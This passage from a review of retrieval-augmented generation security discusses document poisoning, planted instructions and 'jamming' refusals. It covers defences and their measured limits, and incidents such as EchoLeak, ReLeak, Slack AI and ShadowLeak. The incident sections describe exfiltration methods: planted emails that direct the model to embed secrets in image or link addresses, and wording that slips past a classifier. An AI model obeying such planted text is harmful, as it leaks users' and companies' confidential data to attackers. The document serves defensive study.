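In another test, Sung and colleagues added the planted documents for all questions to the collection at once. These made up 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus. Documents planted for one question were also retrieved for others. On NFCorpus, latent semantic analysis retrieved a document planted for that question for 80.5% of questions, but it retrieved at least one planted document for 96.6%, and an average of 7.2 of the ten results were planted. An evaluation that checks only for the documents aimed at each question would miss some of the planted documents retrieved.

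### How much of the question the attacker needs

An attacker rarely knows exactly what someone will type, so Sung and colleagues also built planted documents from only two or four words of each question, chosen at random after removing common words.

On NFCorpus, an attacker who knew two usable words from the question achieved 84.8% exposure, but the typical question there has only two, so this attacker often knew the whole question. The 162 SciFact questions with at least eight usable words are a better test.

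| Words known | Average share of the question's usable words | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 19.9% | 39.5% |
| Four | 39.7% | 89.5% |

An attacker may therefore only need to guess the topic and a few likely words to get a document retrieved, at least in a small collection. In an index of millions, many more legitimate documents would contain the same words, so the attacker's document would probably be retrieved less often.

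Zou and colleagues provide some evidence from larger collections. As a defence, they reworded each question before the search so that the planted texts would no longer match its wording. The planted texts still took 83% of the places on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 70% on MS-MARCO, their third question set. Attack success fell by only 6 to 12 percentage points. The attacker needed to know what users would ask about, but not their exact wording.

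### Planted instructions and refusals

The planted texts described so far make false claims. An attacker may instead hide an instruction to the model in a document, but the instruction has no effect unless the search returns that document. The attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adds a "trigger fragment", optimized across modern embedding models, to get the document retrieved.

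An attacker who knows the question can easily write text that ranks highly for it. Zou and colleagues planted instructions that named the target question and the answer to give. On Natural Questions, these made up 73% of the search results and the attack succeeded 62% of the time. It succeeded more often on HotpotQA (93%), where the planted texts made up 99% of the results.

Adding an instruction to a document that already contains the question hardly affects its rank. In Sung and colleagues' test with BGE-small, exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and fell from 100% to 98.8% on NFCorpus. BM25 rankings also barely changed. Latent semantic analysis was more sensitive to the added text, but harmless text of similar length also changed its rankings. None of the retrievers produced a usable signal that a text was malicious.

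An attacker may also want to stop the assistant from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov called this "jamming" in *Machine Against the RAG* (2025). They planted a "blocker" document that made the system decline a question it could otherwise answer. Sung and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such disruption doesn't depend on planted instructions.

Jamming is hard to notice because refusals are normal. *PoisonedRAG*, for example, prompts the model to reply "I don't know" if the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. A buyer who gets that reply can't tell whether the company has no payment policy or someone has blocked the answer. The attack success rate doesn't include jamming, so a tester has to detect it by asking questions with known answers and counting the refusals.

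### Filtering by overlap and diversity

Zou and colleagues tried some simple filters. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because a language model had written each planted text differently. Checking for awkward writing also worked badly, because the planted texts read about as smoothly as the legitimate ones.

Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents that share too many words with the question. It computes

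C(q, d) = total rarity weight of the question's words found in d / total rarity weight of all the question's words

and rejects a document if C reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed every document that contained the whole question. On SciFact this cost little, since clean nDCG fell from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus it halved clean nDCG, from 0.267 to 0.134.

The short questions in NFCorpus probably explain the difference. If a question has two usable words, a legitimate document that contains both has a C of 1, so the filter removes it even though a keyword search is supposed to find such documents.

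It also works badly against an attacker who uses only part of the question. With documents built from four words, exposure at the 0.95 threshold was still 78.0% on SciFact and 22.3% on NFCorpus. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 cut exposure to 5.3% and 0.3%, but clean nDCG fell to 0.082 and 0.065, which is too low for the search to be useful.

The other method they tested was maximal marginal relevance, which reranks results to make them more varied. It picks the most relevant document first, then repeatedly adds the document with the highest value of

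0.7 × relevance to the question − 0.3 × similarity to the closest document already chosen

Exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. The formula penalizes a document only for resembling one that the system has already picked, so it can't remove a planted document in first place. It may still demote the other four planted documents. nDCG rose from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, which suggests that some honest documents moved up. Exposure doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts one planted document the same as five.

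### Keeping the documents that agree

In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the language model first answers the question from each retrieved document separately. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The language model writes the final answer from that group.

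Suppose the buyer's search returns five texts about supplier invoices. Three honest texts say that the company pays within 30 days, and two planted by the supplier say 7 days. The method keeps the three honest texts because they are the largest consistent group. If the supplier had planted three of the five, the method would keep those instead.

#### The guarantee and its assumptions

If the contradiction check never makes a mistake and fewer than half the documents are planted, the method keeps all the honest documents and no planted ones. This is because every planted document contradicts every honest one, so a consistent group that contains a planted document can't contain any honest ones, and is therefore smaller than the group of all the honest documents.

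Shen and colleagues also prove a result for a checker that makes mistakes. It requires that at most one-fifth of the documents are planted and that

ε₁ < μ / m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here m is the number of honest documents, ε₁ is the chance that the checker reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ is the chance that it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one. μ and δ are constants, with μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the chance that a planted document gets into the chosen group shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

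For ten documents with two planted, m is 8. With μ = 0.25 and a very small δ, the checker may report false contradictions in at most 3% of honest pairs and miss at most 23% of real contradictions. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures are for a slightly different task, but they give little reason to assume an error rate as low as 3%.

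The theorem requires a large number of documents, but more documents also make the first condition harder to meet. With 80 honest documents, the limit on ε₁ falls to 0.3%, so the checker has to be far more accurate.

The proof also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent, but an attacker who finds wording that hides a planted document's contradiction with one honest document may hide its contradictions with all of them. Shen and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. When the checker reported false contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions, the method tolerated about three planted documents out of ten. However, these simulations also generated the mistakes independently.

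The genuine documents must also answer the question. In the three question sets that Shen and colleagues took from earlier work, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. That is two or three documents in ten search results, so a single planted document would make up more than one-fifth of the documents that give an answer. Other documents may give the correct answer in different words, so the number that answer the question is probably somewhat higher.

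#### Results with one planted document

Shen and colleagues retrieved ten web results per question and replaced one with a document containing a malicious instruction. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. Natural Questions scores are percentages of correct answers, and another model graded the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Task and method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
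|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The method prevented most of the damage and had almost no downside when there was no attack, apart from the extra time needed to answer from each document separately. This trade-off is much better than the overlap filter's, but the result is for only one planted document.

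Shen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to get past the contradiction check. When the planted document ranked first, this attack put it into the chosen group for 72% of questions, up from 61%. The final answers were no less accurate, because the wording that got past the check also made the false answer less persuasive.

#### When rank is a sign of trust

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues repeatedly draw small samples of documents, favouring those near the top, and look for agreement among the resulting answers. They argue that a high rank suggests reliability because web search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. The planted document reached the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and 1% when it ranked 50th.

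That argument is weaker for a company index that ranks by similarity alone, where Sung and colleagues' planted documents ranked at the top. It also doesn't fully describe Shen and colleagues' own experiments, in which they reordered the web results with a model that scores relevance, then placed the planted document at a rank they had chosen. The results show what happens to a planted document in 50th place, but not how hard it is for an attacker to rank one higher.

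In the paper's experiments, the system draws 20 samples of two documents from a list of 50, and the top document has about 10% of the total weight. If that document is planted, the paper's formula gives at most a 2.1% chance that too few samples are clean for the guarantee to apply. The limit rises to 38% if the top two documents are planted and 97% if the top three are. With five planted documents, the guarantee no longer applies. The real failure rates may be lower than these limits.

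### Planted texts that don't look alike

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, two other defences, look for clusters of texts whose embeddings lie close together and remove them. The five texts in a PoisonedRAG attack form such a cluster because they all support one claim in similar language.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, tested what happens if the attacker varies the texts. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five. Four of the planted passages supported the same false answer in different styles, and the fifth cast doubt on the evidence for the correct one. The table gives success rates on 100 HotpotQA questions, averaged over three open-weight models.

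| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| RAGuard, which removes odd text and unusually close matches | 5.7% | 63.7% |
| Astute RAG, which also uses the model's own knowledge | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups and combines the results | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7% | 92.3% |

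The varied passages were no more effective against undefended systems, but they got past the filters much more often. In a test with one model, the researchers removed their limits on repeated wording. The filter then kept 43% of the retrieved planted passages, down from 90.5%, while the attack's success rate against an undefended system hardly changed. A defence that scores well against PoisonedRAG may therefore only be detecting repetition.

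The advantage was smaller on Natural Questions, where average success across all the defences rose from 54.1% to 60.6% and PoisonedRAG did better in nine of 27 comparisons.

ReliabilityRAG's theorem covers at most one planted document in five, but the attacker here could fill all five places, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. If all five were planted, the largest group that agreed would consist of planted documents, and the method would keep it. A company that retrieves only five chunks can't rely on a majority vote against someone who can add five documents.

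The low rates for TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG also need caution. If planted passages fill all five places and the filter removes them, hardly any legitimate text is left. The system must then answer from the model's memory or give no answer, and the attack success rate doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a refusal.

Legitimate documents also agree with each other. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved documents. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms for 13% of clean questions. The false alarm rate rose to 39% for clean questions where at least three legitimate documents supported the same answer. The 39% figure comes from only 17 questions, each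 tested with three models.

Even the 13% rate would be a problem in daily use. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, only about one alarm in 150 would be real.

ReliabilityRAG therefore keeps documents that agree, while the cluster filters and TRACE treat agreement as a warning sign. Either approach can be wrong because agreement alone doesn't show whether the documents come from independent sources. If the supplier sends five emails in five styles, their texts may seem to come from five people. The sender addresses show that they came from one sender, unless the supplier used five accounts.

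## Failures reported in deployed assistants

Researchers built nearly all the systems in the experiments so far, so the results don't show whether the products that companies buy fail in the same ways. Case reports settle this for a few products. One reproducible case proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens, because it leaves out the questions and emails that the product handled without trouble. Most of the reports also come from security firms that ran the attacks themselves and sell protection against them.

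The wrong text can enter a prompt for three reasons. If the buyer's assistant reveals the finance director's memo, a faulty filter may have ignored a label that limited the memo to finance staff. Or the filter may have worked, but someone had long ago shared the memo with the whole company, and nobody noticed until the assistant's search found it. The third reason applies to the supplier's email, which gets in because the buyer may read it and it ranks highly, although an outsider wrote it. The vendor can repair a faulty filter, and only the company can narrow a permission that is too broad, but neither repair would keep the supplier's email out.

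### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word and other office software. To answer a question, it searches what the user can access in the company's Microsoft account, including email, files, internal websites and chats. A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that bars Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat processed labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite this policy. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

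The policy restricts the assistant, separately from any restriction on the user. An email d should enter the prompt of a user u only if

P(u, d) = permit and A(d) = permit

Here P is the ordinary access policy and A is the company's rule about what Copilot may process. The bug disabled A in two folders and left P alone. Microsoft made the same distinction in its statement, which appears in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The users had written the emails, so nobody gained access to anything they weren't already allowed to see. NHS England, part of the English health service, had a notice about the bug on its IT support site. Shrivastava reports in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (2026) that NHS England told the BBC that the emails stayed with their authors and that the fault had exposed no patient data.

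This filter failed in real use on customers' data, but nobody has shown that an email reached the wrong person. A leak could still happen indirectly if an employee asked Copilot for a project summary and forwarded it without noticing that one sentence came from a confidential draft.

Office365ITPros tested the policy after the fix had arrived. The tester sent an email labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The policy was working, but the search had still found the email. That reply is harmless when the user wrote the email, but the same reply about someone else's file on redundancies would leak the file's existence.

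It is unclear how long the bug lasted. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* dates it from 21 January. Office365ITPros says customers first reported it that day, and raises the possibility that the fault had always been there. So customers knew of it at least 13 days before Microsoft's advisory. The bug seems to have affected only some folders, and not the inbox, so a company that had tested its policy only on the inbox would have found nothing wrong.

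### Files that employees could already open

Copilot can also reveal confidential information when its permission filter works correctly. In a comic video from December 2026, a fictional employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter, and it tells her that her job ends in February, drawing on a restructuring file marked "Don't Share". John explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) that the mechanism is real. Microsoft says that Copilot shows people only the company data they have permission to view, but many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

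Before assistants, such files often stayed secret because they took too much effort to find. Suppose an employee can open 40,000 files, of which five are sensitive. Someone opening them in random order would read about 6,700 files on average before reaching a sensitive one, which would take 111 hours at one file a minute. An assistant can find the same file in seconds if the question resembles its text. This comparison exaggerates the change, because most companies already had keyword search. But with keyword search, Brenda would have had to look for layoff plans, and she only asked about her goals.

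The evidence that this happens often is weak. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He gave no names or numbers, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents. In *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, Palmer (2026) reported a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. The survey measured fear of exposure rather than how often it happens, and the firm behind it, CoreView, also had an interest in the subject. Detailed cases may be rare because the software did what its settings allowed, which leaves researchers no flaw to report, and because companies have little reason to publicise their own careless sharing.

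No software patch can fix oversharing, because the filter treats forgotten permissions the same as intended ones. Microsoft publishes a guide to cleaning up permissions. Office365ITPros also recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. This partly restores the obscurity those files had before Copilot, but employees with access can still open them directly until someone corrects the permissions.

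### An outside email beside internal files

EchoLeak is an attack on Copilot in which an outsider's email enters the same prompt as a company's private data. The security research group Aim Labs demonstrated it, as Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The outsider emails an employee, and Copilot can find the email in the employee's mailbox when the employee later asks an ordinary work question. The permission filter correctly admits both the email and the internal files because the employee is allowed to read them.

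The email contains instructions for the model to add the most sensitive information in its context to the web address of an image. When the answer appears, the employee's browser requests the image, which sends the information to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such emails, but Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

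The attack works only if the search returns the email, and an email about one subject would match few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with many sections, expecting Copilot to cut it into chunks. They introduced each section as the complete guide to a subject, such as leave of absence or common personnel questions, and repeated the instructions in each one. If each of 30 sections matched a different 1% of the employee's questions, the search would return part of the email for 30% of them. Chunking helped this attacker because each section worked on its own, whereas it broke up the older planted documents in Nie and colleagues' tests.

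Aim Labs had also considered a subtler method, swapping characters in each copy of the instructions, such as "5" for "s". This might spread the copies across the embedding space while leaving them readable to a language model. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which is low for that model. But the researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it used a vector database, so they couldn't tune the copies. This secrecy didn't prevent them from using plain headings.

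Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no retrieval rate. In a mailbox full of genuine personnel emails, the fake guide might often rank too low to be retrieved, so the high exposure rates from laboratory tests may not apply.

The employee's question also affects what the attacker receives. Aim Labs' instructions could extract only what was in the context, such as retrieved documents, the earlier conversation, and the user's and company's names. A question that retrieves the fake leave guide will probably also retrieve real documents about leave. Checking every participant's permissions, as Bhatt and colleagues propose, would help here only if the system counted the author of a retrieved email as a participant.

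Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores rate what an attacker could do and are not evidence that data was stolen.

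### Later attacks on Copilot

In December 2026, Aim Labs' research group, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks of this type on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. All three start with an email that sits in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it during a legitimate request (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

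Depending on the attack, Copilot leaks the data by putting it in an image address, saving a file that contains a link, or running code that contacts the attacker's server. According to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, data from the saved file reached the attacker one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even though the user never opened the file.

Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The separate dates suggest that Microsoft fixed them one at a time. More than a year after EchoLeak, Copilot could still retrieve an outsider's email alongside internal text. Excluding outside email from the search would prevent this, but it would also stop staff from asking Copilot about messages from customers and suppliers. Ravia argues for a narrower rule, under which text from outside the organisation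 can't draw on privileged data. An assistant could approximate this by treating the whole prompt as untrusted once it contains outside text, and then refusing to load images, follow links or run code.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email that made Copilot run another search, collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user still had to click the link. When the model can search again, a small k therefore limits only the text retrieved by the first search.

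Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a malicious link to Copilot's enterprise search. When a victim clicked it, Copilot ran the attacker's query with the victim's permissions and searched their email and files, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. The attacker didn't need to plant a document, so filters for poisoned documents wouldn't have helped. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

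### A one-member channel in Slack

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, searches the public and private data that a user can access, as Willison explains in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024). This data includes messages in public channels that the user has never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an August 2024 report by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how an attacker could use those channels to steal a private message.

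In the demonstration, an employee keeps an API key (a password that programs use) in a private Slack channel. An attacker with an ordinary account in the same workspace creates a public channel with no other members and posts a message there. The message mentions the key by name and tells the model to add the key's value to a link. When the employee asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both the employee's message and the attacker's. Slack AI then shows a fake error notice with a link to log in again, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

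The search stayed within the employee's permissions, and the attacker never gained access to the private channel. The planted message probably ranked well because it named the same key as the question. The demonstration used the key's exact name, but PromptArmor suspects that an attacker could succeed without naming a particular secret, since the search also returned other messages about keys.

An employee who suspected an attack would have had trouble tracing it, because the answer cited only the private channel and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of ordinary search results. In a second demonstration, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, so its citations were an unreliable record of the model's input.

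Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and replied that public messages are meant to be visible to all members. This reply was correct about the permissions but didn't address whether the model should follow instructions in a stranger's message. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its report, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. PromptArmor also warned that hidden instructions in uploaded files might work, but it hadn't tested them.

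### What vendors disclose

The same weakness affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches and reads sources for the user. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made the agent look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and send it to an attacker's website. The table shows how long each flaw took to fix after it was first reported.

| Case | First report | Repair |
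|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | announced 21 August 2024 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | early August 2025 |
| Confidential emails in Copilot Chat | 21 January 2026 | still reaching customers on 10 February 2026 |
| ReLeak | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

These periods are minimums, since each flaw existed for an unknown time before anyone reported it. Slack acted fastest, but only after PromptArmor had publicly disclosed the flaw. Copilot appears so often in these reports partly because researchers are drawn to widely used products, and it has 15 million paid seats according to Office365ITPros. The reports don't establish that it is less safe than its competitors.

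Vendors seldom publish enough for customers to judge their own exposure. Knutsson notes that Microsoft didn't disclose how many organisations the confidential-email bug affected. GCVE's copy of the public vulnerability record for EchoLeak has only a dash for the affected version. Microsoft can change Copilot on its own servers without customers installing anything, so a company can't look up whether it was using a vulnerable version on a given day.

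The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none took place. EchoLeak's email could tell Copilot never to refer to it, and Slack AI's answer left out the attacker's message. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that a company's browser and device logs might show no trace of ShadowLeak's theft, because the data left from the service's own servers. The vendor is then better placed than the customer to look for past attacks. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak, as Ravia reports it, doesn't specify which logs Microsoft checked or how far back they went.

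## What the existing tests measure and what they miss

*Protection Is Not One Event* reviews 118 papers that each tested a defence for RAG. Two people read every paper and sorted it by what its experiments mainly measured, regardless of what it claimed to protect. They chose the same category 90% of the time, and a third person settled the disagreements.

| Main measurement | Papers |
|---|---|
| Resistance to planted text and instructions, or correct crediting of sources (integrity) | 47 |
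| Blocking of forbidden documents or answers (access suppression) | 26 |
| Proof that a system used a particular document | 18 |
| Source wording copied into answers | 8 |
| Reconstruction of documents from embeddings or the index | 7 |
| Personal details in answers | 6 |
| Mathematical privacy bounds and similar indirect measures | 6 |

The 26 papers on access provide less evidence about permission filters than their number suggests. Judging by the review's one-line descriptions, only about seven count forbidden text that the search returned. Others measure how often the model refuses to answer or how accurately a classifier identifies risky questions. One is a study of how much private information 36 people let an assistant store.

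Papers on the same type of defence also differ in what they measure. Forty papers rerank the results or apply a similarity cut-off, and their main measurements fall into five of the seven categories. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few state explicitly what form of leakage they prevent.

Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) report that their defence improved protection, but this doesn't mean that a defence has a 92% chance of working for a company. The reviewers had some concern about the independence of 109 papers, because researchers nearly always tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves. Failed defences are also less likely to be published.

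The reviewers had high concern about how 72 papers (61%) handled uncertainty, because they gave single figures without error ranges, repeated runs or statistical tests. Error ranges can be wide. If an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 questions, the true success rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, so a rival defence with a measured rate of 9% may be just as good.

Most of the simulated attackers could ask few or no questions. The attacker could ask one question in 51 papers and none in 25. Another 31 allowed a fixed series of questions, and 11 let the attacker adapt each question to the previous answers. Only 16 papers modelled an authorised user, although a curious employee has an account and can keep rewording a question.

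Most of the test documents were not sensitive. The most common collections were Natural Questions (35 papers), HotpotQA (31) and MS MARCO (28), which consist of encyclopedia and web pages. Only 12 papers used the Enron emails. The reviewers warn that a low leakage rate on such collections may mean only that the documents contained little worth protecting.

The review's tables also need checking against the original papers. For example, they list the cross-tenant leakage measured by Arceo and Narsing as falling from 80% to zero. The 80% appears to come from their 90 trick prompts, since 98–100% of their ordinary probes produced leaks when there was no check.

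### Copying stopped, facts recovered

The reviewers also ran their own experiment, scoring the same defences in several ways. They used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and the search returned three per question. For each document, people wrote three factual questions that the attacker never saw. The experiment mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

One defence was the guard mentioned earlier, which blocks copied runs of eight tokens even if the attacker has made the model put separators between the words. The automated attacker chose each of its three questions after seeing what the system had released, refused or deleted. The table covers the 40 documents the search found.

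| Defence | Answers with a copied run of 20 tokens | Hidden facts recovered | 95% range for recovered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 46–73% |
| Copying guard | 0% | 48.3% | 37–61% |
| Guard and an instruction to summarise | 0% | 39.2% | 28–51% |
| Guard and permission filter | 0% | 22.5% | 13–32% |

The guard may have protected few of the facts, since the drop in facts recovered from 60.0% to 48.3% is within the uncertainty of either figure. The number of questions mattered far more. With the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A study that allowed only one question would have made the guard look very effective. Nearly all of the increase came with the third question, so it may also depend on what the attacker asked then.

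The 48.3% could overstate or understate how much leaked. The attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers, and some of the Wikipedia facts may already have been in the model's training data. However, the scoring checked for exact answers, and in a separate test it detected only about half of the responses in which human judges saw some recovery.

With correct labels, the permission filter removed every document that the user couldn't open. The 22.5% in the last row comes from documents that the user could open but not quote, which the filter correctly let through.

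The reviewers then tested what happens when 12.5% of documents have no label. When the system let unlabelled documents through, the models copied long passages from 9.4% to 12.5% of the forbidden documents, depending on the model. When it blocked them, copying returned to zero. Blocking reduced accuracy slightly, with the word-overlap score for ordinary answers falling from 0.25–0.37 to 0.23–0.35 across four models. These results are good evidence for denying access whenever a label is missing.

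### What a perfect score leaves unproved

Each common measure covers only part of the path from document to answer, so a system can score perfectly and still be unsafe.

| Measure | Perfect score | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@k | 1: the relevant chunks come first, in the best order | That the user may read them, or that the remaining places hold no planted text |
| Cross-tenant leakage rate | 0%: no probe returns a forbidden chunk | That the labels on real files are correct, that permitted chunks still arrive, or that caches and linked documents don't leak |
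| Exposure | 0%: no planted document enters the top k | That the search still finds legitimate documents, or that it would keep out planted texts of another kind |
| Safe retrieval | 100%: every top ten has relevant evidence and no planted document | That the user may read the evidence, or that the model uses it correctly |
| Attack success rate | 0%: the system never gives the attacker's answer | That it gives the right answer, respects permissions, or would survive a better attack |

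Testers can count only the planted documents they know about. If the supplier's email is already in the purchasing department's index when a test begins, the tester counts it as an ordinary document, and measured exposure stays at zero even when the email ranks first. Sung and colleagues, who defined safe retrieval, also say that this measure is not the probability that a deployed system is safe.

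"Attack success" is the hardest measure to interpret because researchers use it for different events. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one success rate for questions that extract private knowledge and another for planted text that achieves its aim. *RAGuard* (2026) counts an attack as successful only when a poisoned document both outranks the correct one and misleads the model.

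The results in *RAGuard* show that attack success rate alone can make a poor search method look like the better choice. With a tenth of the collection poisoned and no defence in place, BM25 had an attack success rate of zero, but it found the correct document in the top five for only 7% of questions. An embedding search found it for 25.9% and had an attack success rate of 10.1%.

#### Detectors and their thresholds

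Evaluations of filters that screen out planted texts also need to report the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate documents the filter removes. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. Twelve gave no false-positive rate for the threshold the filter would actually use.

At least eight of the evaluations also used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, which makes the texts easy to detect. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the texts released with PoisonedRAG and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of them. A published filter, a different system also called RAGuard, missed 19.1% of the original texts and 76.3% of the edited ones.

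AUROC, a common summary score, can be high even when a detector misses most planted texts. It is the chance that the detector rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a test on medical documents, Kumar and Sahaym padded planted texts with shuffled words until they were as long as legitimate ones. Their own detector had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the planted texts at its normal threshold. With a new threshold that removed 5% of legitimate documents, it missed 32.1%.

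The detector could still tell the two kinds of text apart fairly well, but its threshold no longer fell between them. Shuffled padding is artificial, and the most striking result comes from a detector that Kumar and Sahaym built themselves and don't recommend. Still, a company that adds a new type of document to its index should remeasure its filter's error rates, since a threshold set on the old documents may not suit the new ones.

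### How to read zero leaks

A clean test leaves room for a small leakage rate. Suppose each probe independently has a chance p of returning forbidden text. The chance that n probes all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, the highest leakage rate that a clean test can't reasonably rule out:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

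| Clean probes | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Arceo and Narsing's 300 probes without a leak are therefore consistent with a true leak rate of up to 1%, and Budigi and Sirigiri's 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. If a company's staff ask 500 questions a month that touch on another department's files, a 1% rate would mean five leaks a month. These bounds apply only to the questions and labels in the test, so they don't cover a company whose labels contain more mistakes than the test collection's.

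Near-duplicate probes raise the bound because they tend to succeed or fail together. If ten rewordings of one question all target the same file, and that file has the right label, all ten will probably come back clean. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent probes as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of probes in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For 300 probes in 30 groups of ten, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 55 probes and an upper bound of 5.5%. If the correlation is 1, the test is worth only 30 probes and the bound is about 10%.

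The same problem affects larger tests. In the memory study, every design that began by checking permissions kept forbidden items out of all 100,000 contexts, which gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate. But those contexts came from 10,000 generated histories, and if contexts from the same history fail together, the bound is 0.03%.

A probe also doesn't test the filter if the search would have missed the forbidden text anyway. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with long memories, includes 73 questions from people who shouldn't learn the answer. A BM25 search left the conversation containing the secret out of its top ten results for 76.7% of these questions. Only the other 17 could test whether the system would withhold a secret it had found. Even if none of those 17 had leaked the secret, the upper bound on the leak rate would be 16%, compared with 4% for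 73 useful probes.

### Public benchmarks

The public benchmarks for RAG security mostly test either permissions or harmful text. None of those described here appears to score permissions, ranking and chunking together.

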